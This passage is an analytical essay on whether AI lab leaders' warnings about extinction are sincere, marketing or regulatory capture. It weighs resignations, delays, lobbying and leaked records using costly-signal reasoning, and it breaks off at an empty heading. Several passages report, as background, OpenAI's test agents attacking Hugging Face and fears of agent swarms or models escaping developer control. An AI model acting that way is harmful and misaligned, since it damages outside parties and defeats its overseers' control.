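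The advertising explanation doesn't fit this pattern well. If fear sold AI, Altman had reason to keep spreading it while OpenAI was growing so quickly, but he said less about extinction. The change is easier to explain as softening, because investors, lawyers and regulators all gave him reasons to sound calm. He may also have changed his mind. ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked, which could have reassured someone who had expected AI to be harder to control. Lovely, however, thinks it would be a grave mistake to draw conclusions about superintelligence from that.

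By September 2026 Altman was warning of the danger again, and ABC News connected the companies' warnings to the US midterm elections and to the stock market listings they hoped to profit from. Coxon's resignation that month had put the danger back in the headlines, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. Someone who believed the warnings would have spoken up then, but so would an executive preparing to sell shares. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is true and makes its timing less suspicious. Altman's timing is harder to defend, given his 2025 Senate testimony.

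### What other technology executives say

Lovely reasoned that if warnings of extinction helped the technology industry, its most powerful executives would be repeating them. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and together they accounted for half the growth in the S&P 500 stock index since ChatGPT's release. But Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company who said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence.

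The rest mostly played the danger down or avoided the subject. Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and said in 2024 that nothing his industry would build in the following year came close to that kind of risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". When Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction on television, he called for regulation without answering the question. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion during the two years Lovely looked at, so investors didn't need Huang to warn them about extinction to buy its shares.

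Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, went further than most when he told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of the technology it was developing. The narrator then said this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Lovely couldn't tell whether the program was paraphrasing something else Pichai said or guessing what he meant, but the narrator's version of the warning was much milder than Pichai's.

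Lovely's argument is strong against the idea that the whole industry uses fear as advertising, but weaker against the idea of regulatory capture, because companies have different interests. A reader commenting on the survey pointed to research on Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub had argued that regulators should leave openly shared AI models alone, while its partner OpenAI was arguing that the most powerful models shouldn't be open at all. Each position suited the company that took it. A lab with a lead to protect may gain from strict rules, while a chipmaker that sells to everyone would lose, so Huang's indifference shows little about Altman's reasons.

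The executives split more openly in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. Huamani collected their responses in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman supported "pacing", which he said meant progress that was still rapid but slower than it could be. Musk wrote "Dario is right". That summer, he had suggested that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's new models before release, because they had the knowledge to find problems and an incentive to report them. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

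Microsoft's Satya Nadella also welcomed deliberate pacing and the idea of outside evaluators, but objected that "this cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Lovely's description of the industry as mostly dismissive fit Microsoft in 2023, when Nadella told *Wired* he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, but it no longer does.

Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that customers will only want agents that do what they ask, so every lab already has a strong reason to align its models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He said Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. Huang thought companies should pause if they found a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", and he saw no need for new laws.

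Zuckerberg's argument applies to faults that customers notice. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and were still in testing, so no customer could have punished OpenAI by leaving. Huamani reports that Zuckerberg also mentioned "significant liability", which covers harm to outsiders better. But liability is a weak deterrent against the catastrophes in the warnings, because a company can pay damages only if it survives and someone is left to sue it.

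Rejecting a slowdown can be self-interested too. Huang sells the chips that companies use in the AI race. Zuckerberg's motive is less clear, because a company that is behind would benefit if its rivals slowed down and it didn't have to. That may be why he objected to coordination but not to other companies slowing down on their own. Someone who sincerely thought the danger was exaggerated would also say this. The split is therefore equally consistent with regulatory capture, in which the companies that stand to lose object, and with ordinary disagreement about AI.

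### Rules that would bind the company asking for them

In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The leaders of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, so their companies' opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that they simply act on their fears. It is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's explanation, since companies trying to capture regulators would want to shape such a bill rather than defeat it. A sincere person could have opposed the bill because they thought it was badly written, although Lovely found that few of the arguments against it held up.

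A year later, Anthropic supported California's more modest transparency bill, SB 53, and Amodei cited it in his answer to Sacks. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) explains that the bill exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that hurting startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers.

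This is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 was a weapon against startups, but it doesn't address larger rivals. Suppose, as an invented figure, that following a rule costs $5 million a year. A company just above the threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on it. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 at $65 billion, so Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%. Publishing a safety protocol may cost much less than $5 million, but any fixed cost is easier for a bigger company to bear. A leader can therefore back a rule that binds their own company and still gain an advantage over a competitor.

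The dispute resumed that August. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that Anthropic wanted a world in which only it and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing power is so expensive, but denied that this would leave only one or a few companies. Sacks answered that a regulator would leave new models waiting in long queues for approval. A revenue threshold would not remove that delay for companies above it.

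Some of the September 2026 proposals would be more intrusive than SB 53. In his essay, Amodei asks frontier labs to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements and for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Someone who only wanted publicity would have little reason to let outside evaluators in. But the commitments are voluntary, and hosting a few evaluators costs companies this large very little.

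A slowdown would also cost the leading labs less than it seems. At a Salesforce conference in September, Amodei said that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the possible value of existing AI. If he is right, Anthropic could keep selling its current models for years during a freeze. That is a good argument for slowing down, but it also means that lab leaders who support a slowdown don't thereby prove that they are willing to sacrifice much.

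### What leaders say in private

Some of the best evidence against the advertising explanation comes from Zuckerberg, who doesn't share the fears. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought several Facebook researchers to help, including Yann LeCun. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. So Zuckerberg thought talk of extinction was bad for business. Baker held much the same view in 2026, when he complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry.

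Lovely also asked an employee of one of the leading AI companies whether the founders took extinction risk seriously. The employee, who had discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant", said it was usually "quite a genuine concern". The source is one anonymous person with a possible stake in the company's reputation, although Lovely writes that the answer matches his own reporting.

Baker, however, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had privately said he expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". That would suggest an interest in dominance, but Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei hadn't denied it himself. Without a recording or a named witness, the remark is weak evidence.

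Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is an extreme example of someone whose reported private views are more alarming than his public statements. Several people say he has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist" and called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution. Page doesn't run a frontier lab, but his case shows why a leader's sincere belief in the danger isn't necessarily reassuring, because someone can believe that AI may replace humanity and not mind.

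Hinton's remark is similarly limited as evidence about the lab leaders. He worked at Google until 2023 and knows many of the people involved, but he was talking about "people in big companies" in general. His description fits an executive who is worried but never mentions it better than it fits Amodei.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics like Gebru and Shoker also argue that the warnings distract from real harms that AI causes today, whatever the leaders intend. Swoboda and colleagues set this out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that if these effects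 occur, the talk distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues examine whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would be a distraction.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. The paper finds no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth, and suggests that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. More money could also pay for work on present harms. This reply is reasonable, but a lack of evidence doesn't prove that frightening predictions attracted no investors.

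Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but many academics and others with nothing to sell also signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives' influence comes from money and power, and that executives in other industries had it long before AI. Tobacco and energy companies usually used their influence to downplay risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that arguing for self-regulation can draw attention away from present harms, but they consider this normal corporate behavior and think warnings of extinction tend to undermine it.

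They find little sign that companies steer discussion toward the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. That same year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety risks. One apology from Google is weak evidence about a whole industry. The allegation against OpenAI fits the explanation that companies soften their warnings, because a company that wanted to spread fear would have no reason to stop its staff from talking.

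Since the paper came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have warned the UN Security Council about AI. Companies now clearly put future dangers at the center of public discussion, which makes Shoker's complaint more plausible than it would have been in 2024. But the Associated Press report lists "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the subjects that the warnings draw attention away from, and those incidents did much to prompt the latest warnings. The attack on Hugging Face was both a present harm and a small example of the loss of control that people fear.

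The paper notes that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California has since passed SB 53, so legislators sometimes write laws about severe risks, but it didn't repeal the earlier laws.

The second premise assumes that paying attention to one danger necessarily reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues answer that concern about extinction can lead people to consider other risks, and that interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown. They admit that the two concerns sometimes conflict. For example, someone worried about bias might want a company to spend its effort cleaning its training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

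The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so readers may want to compare its evidence with a critic's. Even if the paper is right about the effects, a leader could have tried to distract the public and failed. The paper's evidence counts against the advertising explanation only where it shows companies avoiding the subject of danger.

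### The weakest explanation and the ones that look alike

The evidence weakens the advertising explanation most, at least as an account of why the warnings began. The people with the most to sell mostly avoided the subject, and some thought it hurt sales. Advertising is a better explanation for narrower warnings. A company that says AI will soon make cyberattacks much worse can then sell protection against them, but it has no similar product to sell against extinction. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) write in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from cyber-defense tools in this way.

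Sincere belief is much harder to distinguish from a desire for regulatory capture. Either motive would lead the head of a leading lab to ask for tests, inspections and a regulator, and provoke complaints from companies further behind. A desire for capture can't easily explain what Altman and Musk said before they had labs to protect, but it could have influenced which rules they asked for later. A better test would be how leaders respond to a rule that fell hardest on whichever company was ahead, such as a limit on the largest training runs, which would let smaller developers catch up. A leader who wanted to hold back rivals would oppose it, while one who feared the next model might accept it.

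A leader who says what he believes also sounds much like one who believes something worse and softens it, because both give serious but measured warnings. When Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 25%, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether his private figure is 25% or 50%. Altman's changes of tone are even harder to interpret, since they could reflect new evidence, softening or whatever suited OpenAI that year. According to Constantin, Sacks told technology companies in September 2026 to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Krueger, who believes the leaders are frightened, would agree that their motivation is not purely altruistic.

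## Whose motives are known: private records and costly acts

Two kinds of evidence can reveal more about lab leaders' motives than their public warnings do: what they gave up that an insincere person would have kept, and what they wrote or said without expecting the public to find out. Outsiders have much more of this evidence about some leaders than about others.

### What makes an act a costly signal

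Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a driver signals a turn. It is much less informative when the speaker gains by convincing people, because an insincere speaker will use the same words. The July 2026 letter on pacing AI is close to cheap talk. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed it with his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann. The letter still left their company free to carry on.

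A costly signal is an act that a sincere person would find worth its price and an insincere person would not. The economist Michael Spence explained the idea in 1973 with university degrees. If studying is harder for less able people, a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing useful. If *b* is the benefit of being believed, an act separates the sincere from the insincere when

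cost to a sincere person < *b* < cost to an insincere person.

If the act costs both of them less than *b*, both will do it, and if it costs both more, neither will.

A delay or a lost contract costs a company the same amount, *m*, whatever its leader believes. But a sincere leader also values the sacrifice's effect on safety, at *v*, so that leader's net loss is only *m* − *v*. The condition becomes *m* − *v* < *b* < *m*.

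Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader gains 10 from being believed and loses 15 by making a sacrifice for safety. A leader who values the effect on safety at 8 has a net loss of 7, which is less than the 10 gained, and goes ahead. One who doesn't care about safety refuses. If being believed is worth 20, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, both go ahead and observers can't tell from the act who is sincere. If being believed is worth 10 but the sincere leader values the effect on safety at only 2, neither goes ahead, so the lack of a sacrifice doesn't prove that a leader is insincere.

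### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His post had more than 115 million views.

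Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they can keep any of their shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Fortune (2026) reported that the company was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. At that valuation, even a small grant might have been worth a lot.

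Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, received the first shares, and then posted the same message. His early exit is therefore a fairly good costly signal, though it cost him only the shares he would have received by waiting. He may also have had other reasons for leaving, and he could benefit from his sudden fame.

He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he could still profit from giving a frightening warning if such warnings make AI companies look more valuable. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which is an unlikely way to raise its share price. He also told Axios that he worried about what pressure would make Anthropic do later, but that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Someone trying to hurt his former employer would probably have left out that last point.

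The resignation is good evidence that Coxon believes what he wrote. It is weaker evidence for his claim that many senior people at the labs, whom he hears "express fear privately", tone down what they tell reporters (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He didn't name any of them, so nobody can compare their private remarks with their public ones.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

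A skeptic could read Hubinger's 10% as a boast about how powerful the technology is. His admission about the missing plan is much harder to explain that way, because a company selling shares has every reason to say that it can control its product. Hubinger's estimate also gives little sign that Amodei was softening his own, because Amodei's public figure of 25% is higher than Hubinger's minimum, although it covers more outcomes than extinction. All three researchers chose to work at a company known for worrying about AI, so their remarks are little help in judging what people at Meta or Google think.

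### Amodei's essays and the six-week delay

Four days after Coxon quit, Amodei (2026) argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

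The essay mostly asks others to act. Limits on the speed of progress would depend on other companies and on governments. The only step Anthropic committed to alone was giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei used as a comparison, are effective only because the government can punish banks. He also observed that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

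OpenAI seemed to pass that test when it announced that it would not list its shares in 2026. Altman said a listing would be unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished, according to *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a profile of Anthropic by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. But Fortune had already reported that OpenAI's listing was slipping toward 2027, so the company may have given up nothing by making the announcement. The same profile cites people who thought a listing was consistent with Anthropic's promises, since public companies have to disclose more. Anthropic's filing for investors supports their view, because it contained the warning about uninsurable catastrophes that nonprofits later quoted in court. Neither company's decision about a listing therefore reveals much about its leader's sincerity.

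On November 30, Amodei announced a delay that looked more like a sacrifice. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and saying that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

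Using its model, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop research, so its researchers can presumably use what they learn in the meantime when the run starts.

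Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop better ones. The group expects this to matter more. If the company kept doing this throughout AI's takeover of AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

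These estimates measure the effect on danger, not the cost to Anthropic, and a sincere person can make a large sacrifice that achieves little. But an act with a small effect is a worse signal of sincerity, because a sincere leader's net loss differs from an insincere leader's only by *v*, the value of what the act achieves. If a six-week delay gains two or three days, *v* is small, and both kinds of leader face nearly the same decision. Amodei could answer that he delayed the run to protect the model from theft and align it better, and that two or three days is the wrong measure of those benefits.

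The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Other news may have contributed, and Amodei couldn't have been sure beforehand how investors would react. But if investors reward a company for looking careful, a leader who cared only about the share price would also have had a reason to announce the delay.

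Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway, or whether the nonprofits' lawsuit that month influenced the timing. The embedded evaluators might be able to find out. In early September, after the labs had made some temporary changes of pace, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Moving 100 people is easier to verify than postponing a start date, because those people know what they now work on.

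Anthropic's delay is still better evidence of sincerity than anything OpenAI did that autumn. OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than its best public one on August 28, and within days its leaders were warning that AI was entering a frightening phase. By its own account, it paused training its most capable models only after Florida had gone to court. The court case gave OpenAI a strong reason to slow down, whatever its chief executive believed.

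### The scaling policy and Anthropic's other sacrifices

Since 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it should have as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026 the company dropped part of it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, says the new version abandons Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his criticism and a reply from Amodei, who defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

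A promise like this requires almost no sacrifice until the company wants to train a model that it can't show to be safe. A company that can drop the promise before then never has to make that sacrifice, so the original policy was a weaker signal than it seemed in 2023. But a sincere leader could also have dropped it, believing that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. The change doesn't show whether Amodei is sincere, but it removes a way of finding out, because outsiders can no longer hold the company to a commitment to stop.

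Amodei (2026) has since made a looser promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise leaves that judgment to the people who would lose most by stopping.

Calvin listed nine things he thought contradicted Anthropic's image, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and an employee's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that some were ordinary business and accepted that the company could have handled others better. He then listed expensive decisions from the past year, including supporting California's SB 53, using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and contributing 5% in stock to a public benefit fund.

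The dispute with the Pentagon is the best test on Amodei's list. Anthropic wanted a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. According to 虎嗅网, it lost a $200 million contract, only about 2% of its annualized revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025. But the government was also threatening to label it a risk to the military's supply chain, which could have cost it far more. An insincere company would probably have signed without the promise, so the sacrifice shows that Anthropic cared about surveillance and weapons, though a leader could care a great deal about both and still think extinction unlikely.

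Amodei admits that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for any single item on his list. Filters against biological weapons also protect Anthropic from lawsuits, and a reputation for caution helps it recruit. His better argument is that a critic would need one cynical explanation for the whole list. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions cost the company a lot, but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. A fairer test would start with every decision in which safety and revenue conflicted, including those neither man mentioned, but only people inside the company could list them.

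### Lobbying and political spending

Private lobbying shows what a company asks for when it doesn't expect voters to read the request. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay the evaluators who tested their models, and the bill would override some state laws.

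Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was, and that business interests had won out over safety. The danger Amodei described in September would easily exceed the $1 billion limit. But Amodei thought it was six to twelve months away, and a court might well decide that a risk six months off isn't imminent. Someone who feared that danger should have wanted the government to be able to act sooner.

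Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated Anthropic's published June proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz answered that a bill a company circulates is its opening request, and that this one already gave away too much. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

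In his November essay, Amodei said a federal law should mostly set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training runs as well as releases. For the advocates, this is a clear improvement. Either the criticism persuaded Anthropic or it made the earlier position embarrassing. The revised text should be a better guide than the essay.

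Donors' motives are easier to infer when they fund something unpopular. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into funds of its own. These donations earn little public goodwill, so the most natural explanation is that the donors want lighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards. This could also be sincere, but it helps the company's reputation for caution and was about 0.2% of its annualized revenue. The donation from Brockman and his wife is stronger evidence because they spent their own money, but it is evidence of what Brockman wants, and Altman may want something different.

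### What outsiders know about each leader

Much depends on who decided what the public would see.

| Leader | Main evidence from behind closed doors | Who chose what came out |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | The board's decision to dismiss him, plus emails, testimony and a colleague's memo | Mostly opponents and former colleagues |
| Musk | Emails with OpenAI's other founders | Both sides in his lawsuit |
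| Amodei | Reported remarks to investors and colleagues | Journalists and their sources |
| Hassabis | Long interviews with a biographer, and leaked company documents | Hassabis, the biographer and whoever leaked the documents |
| Zuckerberg | One secondhand account of a meeting, and court records about training data | An author and opposing lawyers |
| Heads of Chinese labs | A few interviews and conversations with visitors | Mostly the leaders themselves |

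In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A law firm that OpenAI hired later concluded that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

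In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for Altman's dismissal, testified about a memo he had written to other directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had relied heavily on material from another executive, so the memo and that executive's complaints are not independent sources. Much of the rest of the record comes from journalists. Altman gave interviews to Keach Hagey for her biography of him, while Karen Hao wrote a more hostile history of OpenAI without the company's cooperation.

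All this is evidence about whether Altman is honest with colleagues, and it is a good reason to want independent confirmation of what he says about an unreleased model. It doesn't show why he builds AI, since a man who misleads his board could still be terrified of extinction. The lawsuit also depended partly on whether OpenAI's founders had broken promises to Musk about staying a nonprofit, and the answer wouldn't settle what Altman believes about the danger.

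**Musk.** By suing, Musk exposed his own correspondence too. His emails show that he feared Hassabis might become a dictator with AGI, while his co-founders feared the same of Musk. In 2018 he backed a plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla. He may have sincerely believed both that the technology was dangerous and that he was the right person to control it, and the two beliefs together explain his conduct better than either alone. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reported the fears about Hassabis, as retold by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its summary claimed that Hassabis had "planned to be an 'AGI dictator'", but the emails can show only that his rivals suspected this.

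Amodei consistently writes in his essays that he went into biology to find treatments for disease, moved to AI because he thought it would find them faster, and then became worried about its risks. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The New York Times interviewed classmates, teachers, friends and colleagues for a profile in November 2026, but Amodei declined to talk to the paper. According to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of the profile, his father's death in 2006 changed the course of his life. That supports part of his account, but it can't show that medicine still motivates him.

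According to an investigation by The Information, a director at a closed meeting with investors and advisers in 2026 suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Attendees recalled that Amodei refused at once because he thought this technology raised more existential questions than earlier ones had. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of the article, also reports that before GPT-3's training had even started, his safety team at OpenAI worried that the model might reach AGI, and that this worry held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. So he was expressing sincere fear to people who would have preferred to hear something else. But that fear also became part of Anthropic's marketing. During the World Cup that summer, the company ran a television advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones.

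Amodei's conduct at OpenAI is harder to reconcile with his caution. In Hao's account, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that it would have time to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually, but he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand of the advanced chips that Microsoft was about to supply, at a time when a few dozen counted as large-scale. His team also published research, which competitors could use, showing how much models improved with more data and computing power. Critics among the safety advocates conclude that he did more than almost anyone to start the AI race, which he now wants to slow.

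Amodei would answer that somebody else would have done it soon. Hao's reporting casts some doubt on that. Google's leaders resisted a similar effort until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese companies began spending heavily only after ChatGPT showed there was money to be made. This history is good evidence that Amodei misjudged or accepted the effect of his work. It does little to show that he wasn't afraid, since his argument for going fast depended on the danger being real.

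**Hassabis.** In Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby says he persuaded Hassabis to cooperate with a biography by telling him that someone would write one anyway, and that if he was going to disrupt everyone's lives, he "had better explain" his motives. Mallaby calls Hassabis "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field". But he spent many hours with Hassabis and judged the other leaders from farther away, so he isn't well placed to rank them.

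The leaked documents are better evidence of motives than the verdict. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis wanted an independent board to have the final say over how the company used its AI. After the first attempt failed, he and his colleagues spent three years secretly negotiating with Google, under the name Project Mario, about how to govern AI inside a profit-making company. Google refused to give outsiders power over its technology.

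Because the talks were secret, Hassabis could hardly have been trying to impress the public. In the earlier notation, *b* was close to zero, so he must have wanted something from the talks themselves. He may have wanted safety, or he may have wanted independence, since a board that limited Google's control would have left DeepMind with more. When the talks failed he stayed, and he now runs Google's main AI lab. A leader who cared about oversight above everything else might have resigned, though Hassabis may have thought he would have more influence by staying.

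Outsiders know much less about Zuckerberg and the heads of Chinese labs than about the other leaders. Apart from the 2014 meeting in which he tried to calm Musk's fears, the most revealing records about Zuckerberg and AI come from a copyright case. In those records, Meta employees wrote that they had approval to train on a library of pirated books after escalating the question to "MZ". This suggests he was willing to take legal risks to keep up with competitors, but it has nothing to do with the risk of extinction.

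Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese business publication in 2023 and 2024 that his goal was AGI, but interviews are not private records. Mallaby spent eight days in China and heard both leading academics and the heads of AI companies talk about safety, by which they meant AI acting against people's wishes and not only political censorship. He didn't name the executives in his conversation with Mounk. Because they were speaking to a well-known foreign author, their remarks are only slightly better evidence of their motives than a press release.

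### Why more documents can make a leader look worse

Most people who write thousands of messages about money, rivals and power will write some that look terrible in a newspaper. The number of bad ones that become public depends on how many documents come out as well as on the person's character:

expected number of damaging documents = share that are damaging × number released.

Suppose a lawsuit releases 2,000 of one leader's messages and 1% of them are damaging, so the public sees about 20 damaging messages. Another leader's messages are damaging 3% of the time, but only 100 come out, so the public sees about three. The first leader looks far worse, despite having a smaller share of damaging messages. These figures are invented, but leaders do differ in how much they have been exposed. Altman has been through a boardroom revolt and a lawsuit from a former partner, while Zuckerberg has faced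 nothing comparable over AI risk.

Comparing percentages instead of totals would help only if the released documents were a fair sample. Opposing lawyers pick the worst messages they can find, and a leader who cooperates with a biographer can steer attention toward the best. Leaders' writing habits also affect which records exist. The Information reported that at OpenAI, Amodei used to write memos on a computer with no network connection and hand out printed copies. He did this for security, but it would also leave fewer documents for a court to find. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, argued about control of the company by email, and Musk's lawyers eventually obtained the emails.

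Ranking leaders by how bad their disclosed messages look would therefore be a mistake. A single document can still be decisive if it contradicts a leader's specific public statement. But the lack of such a document doesn't count in favor of Zuckerberg or the head of a Chinese lab, because so few people have had the chance to look for one.

### When leaders deceive themselves

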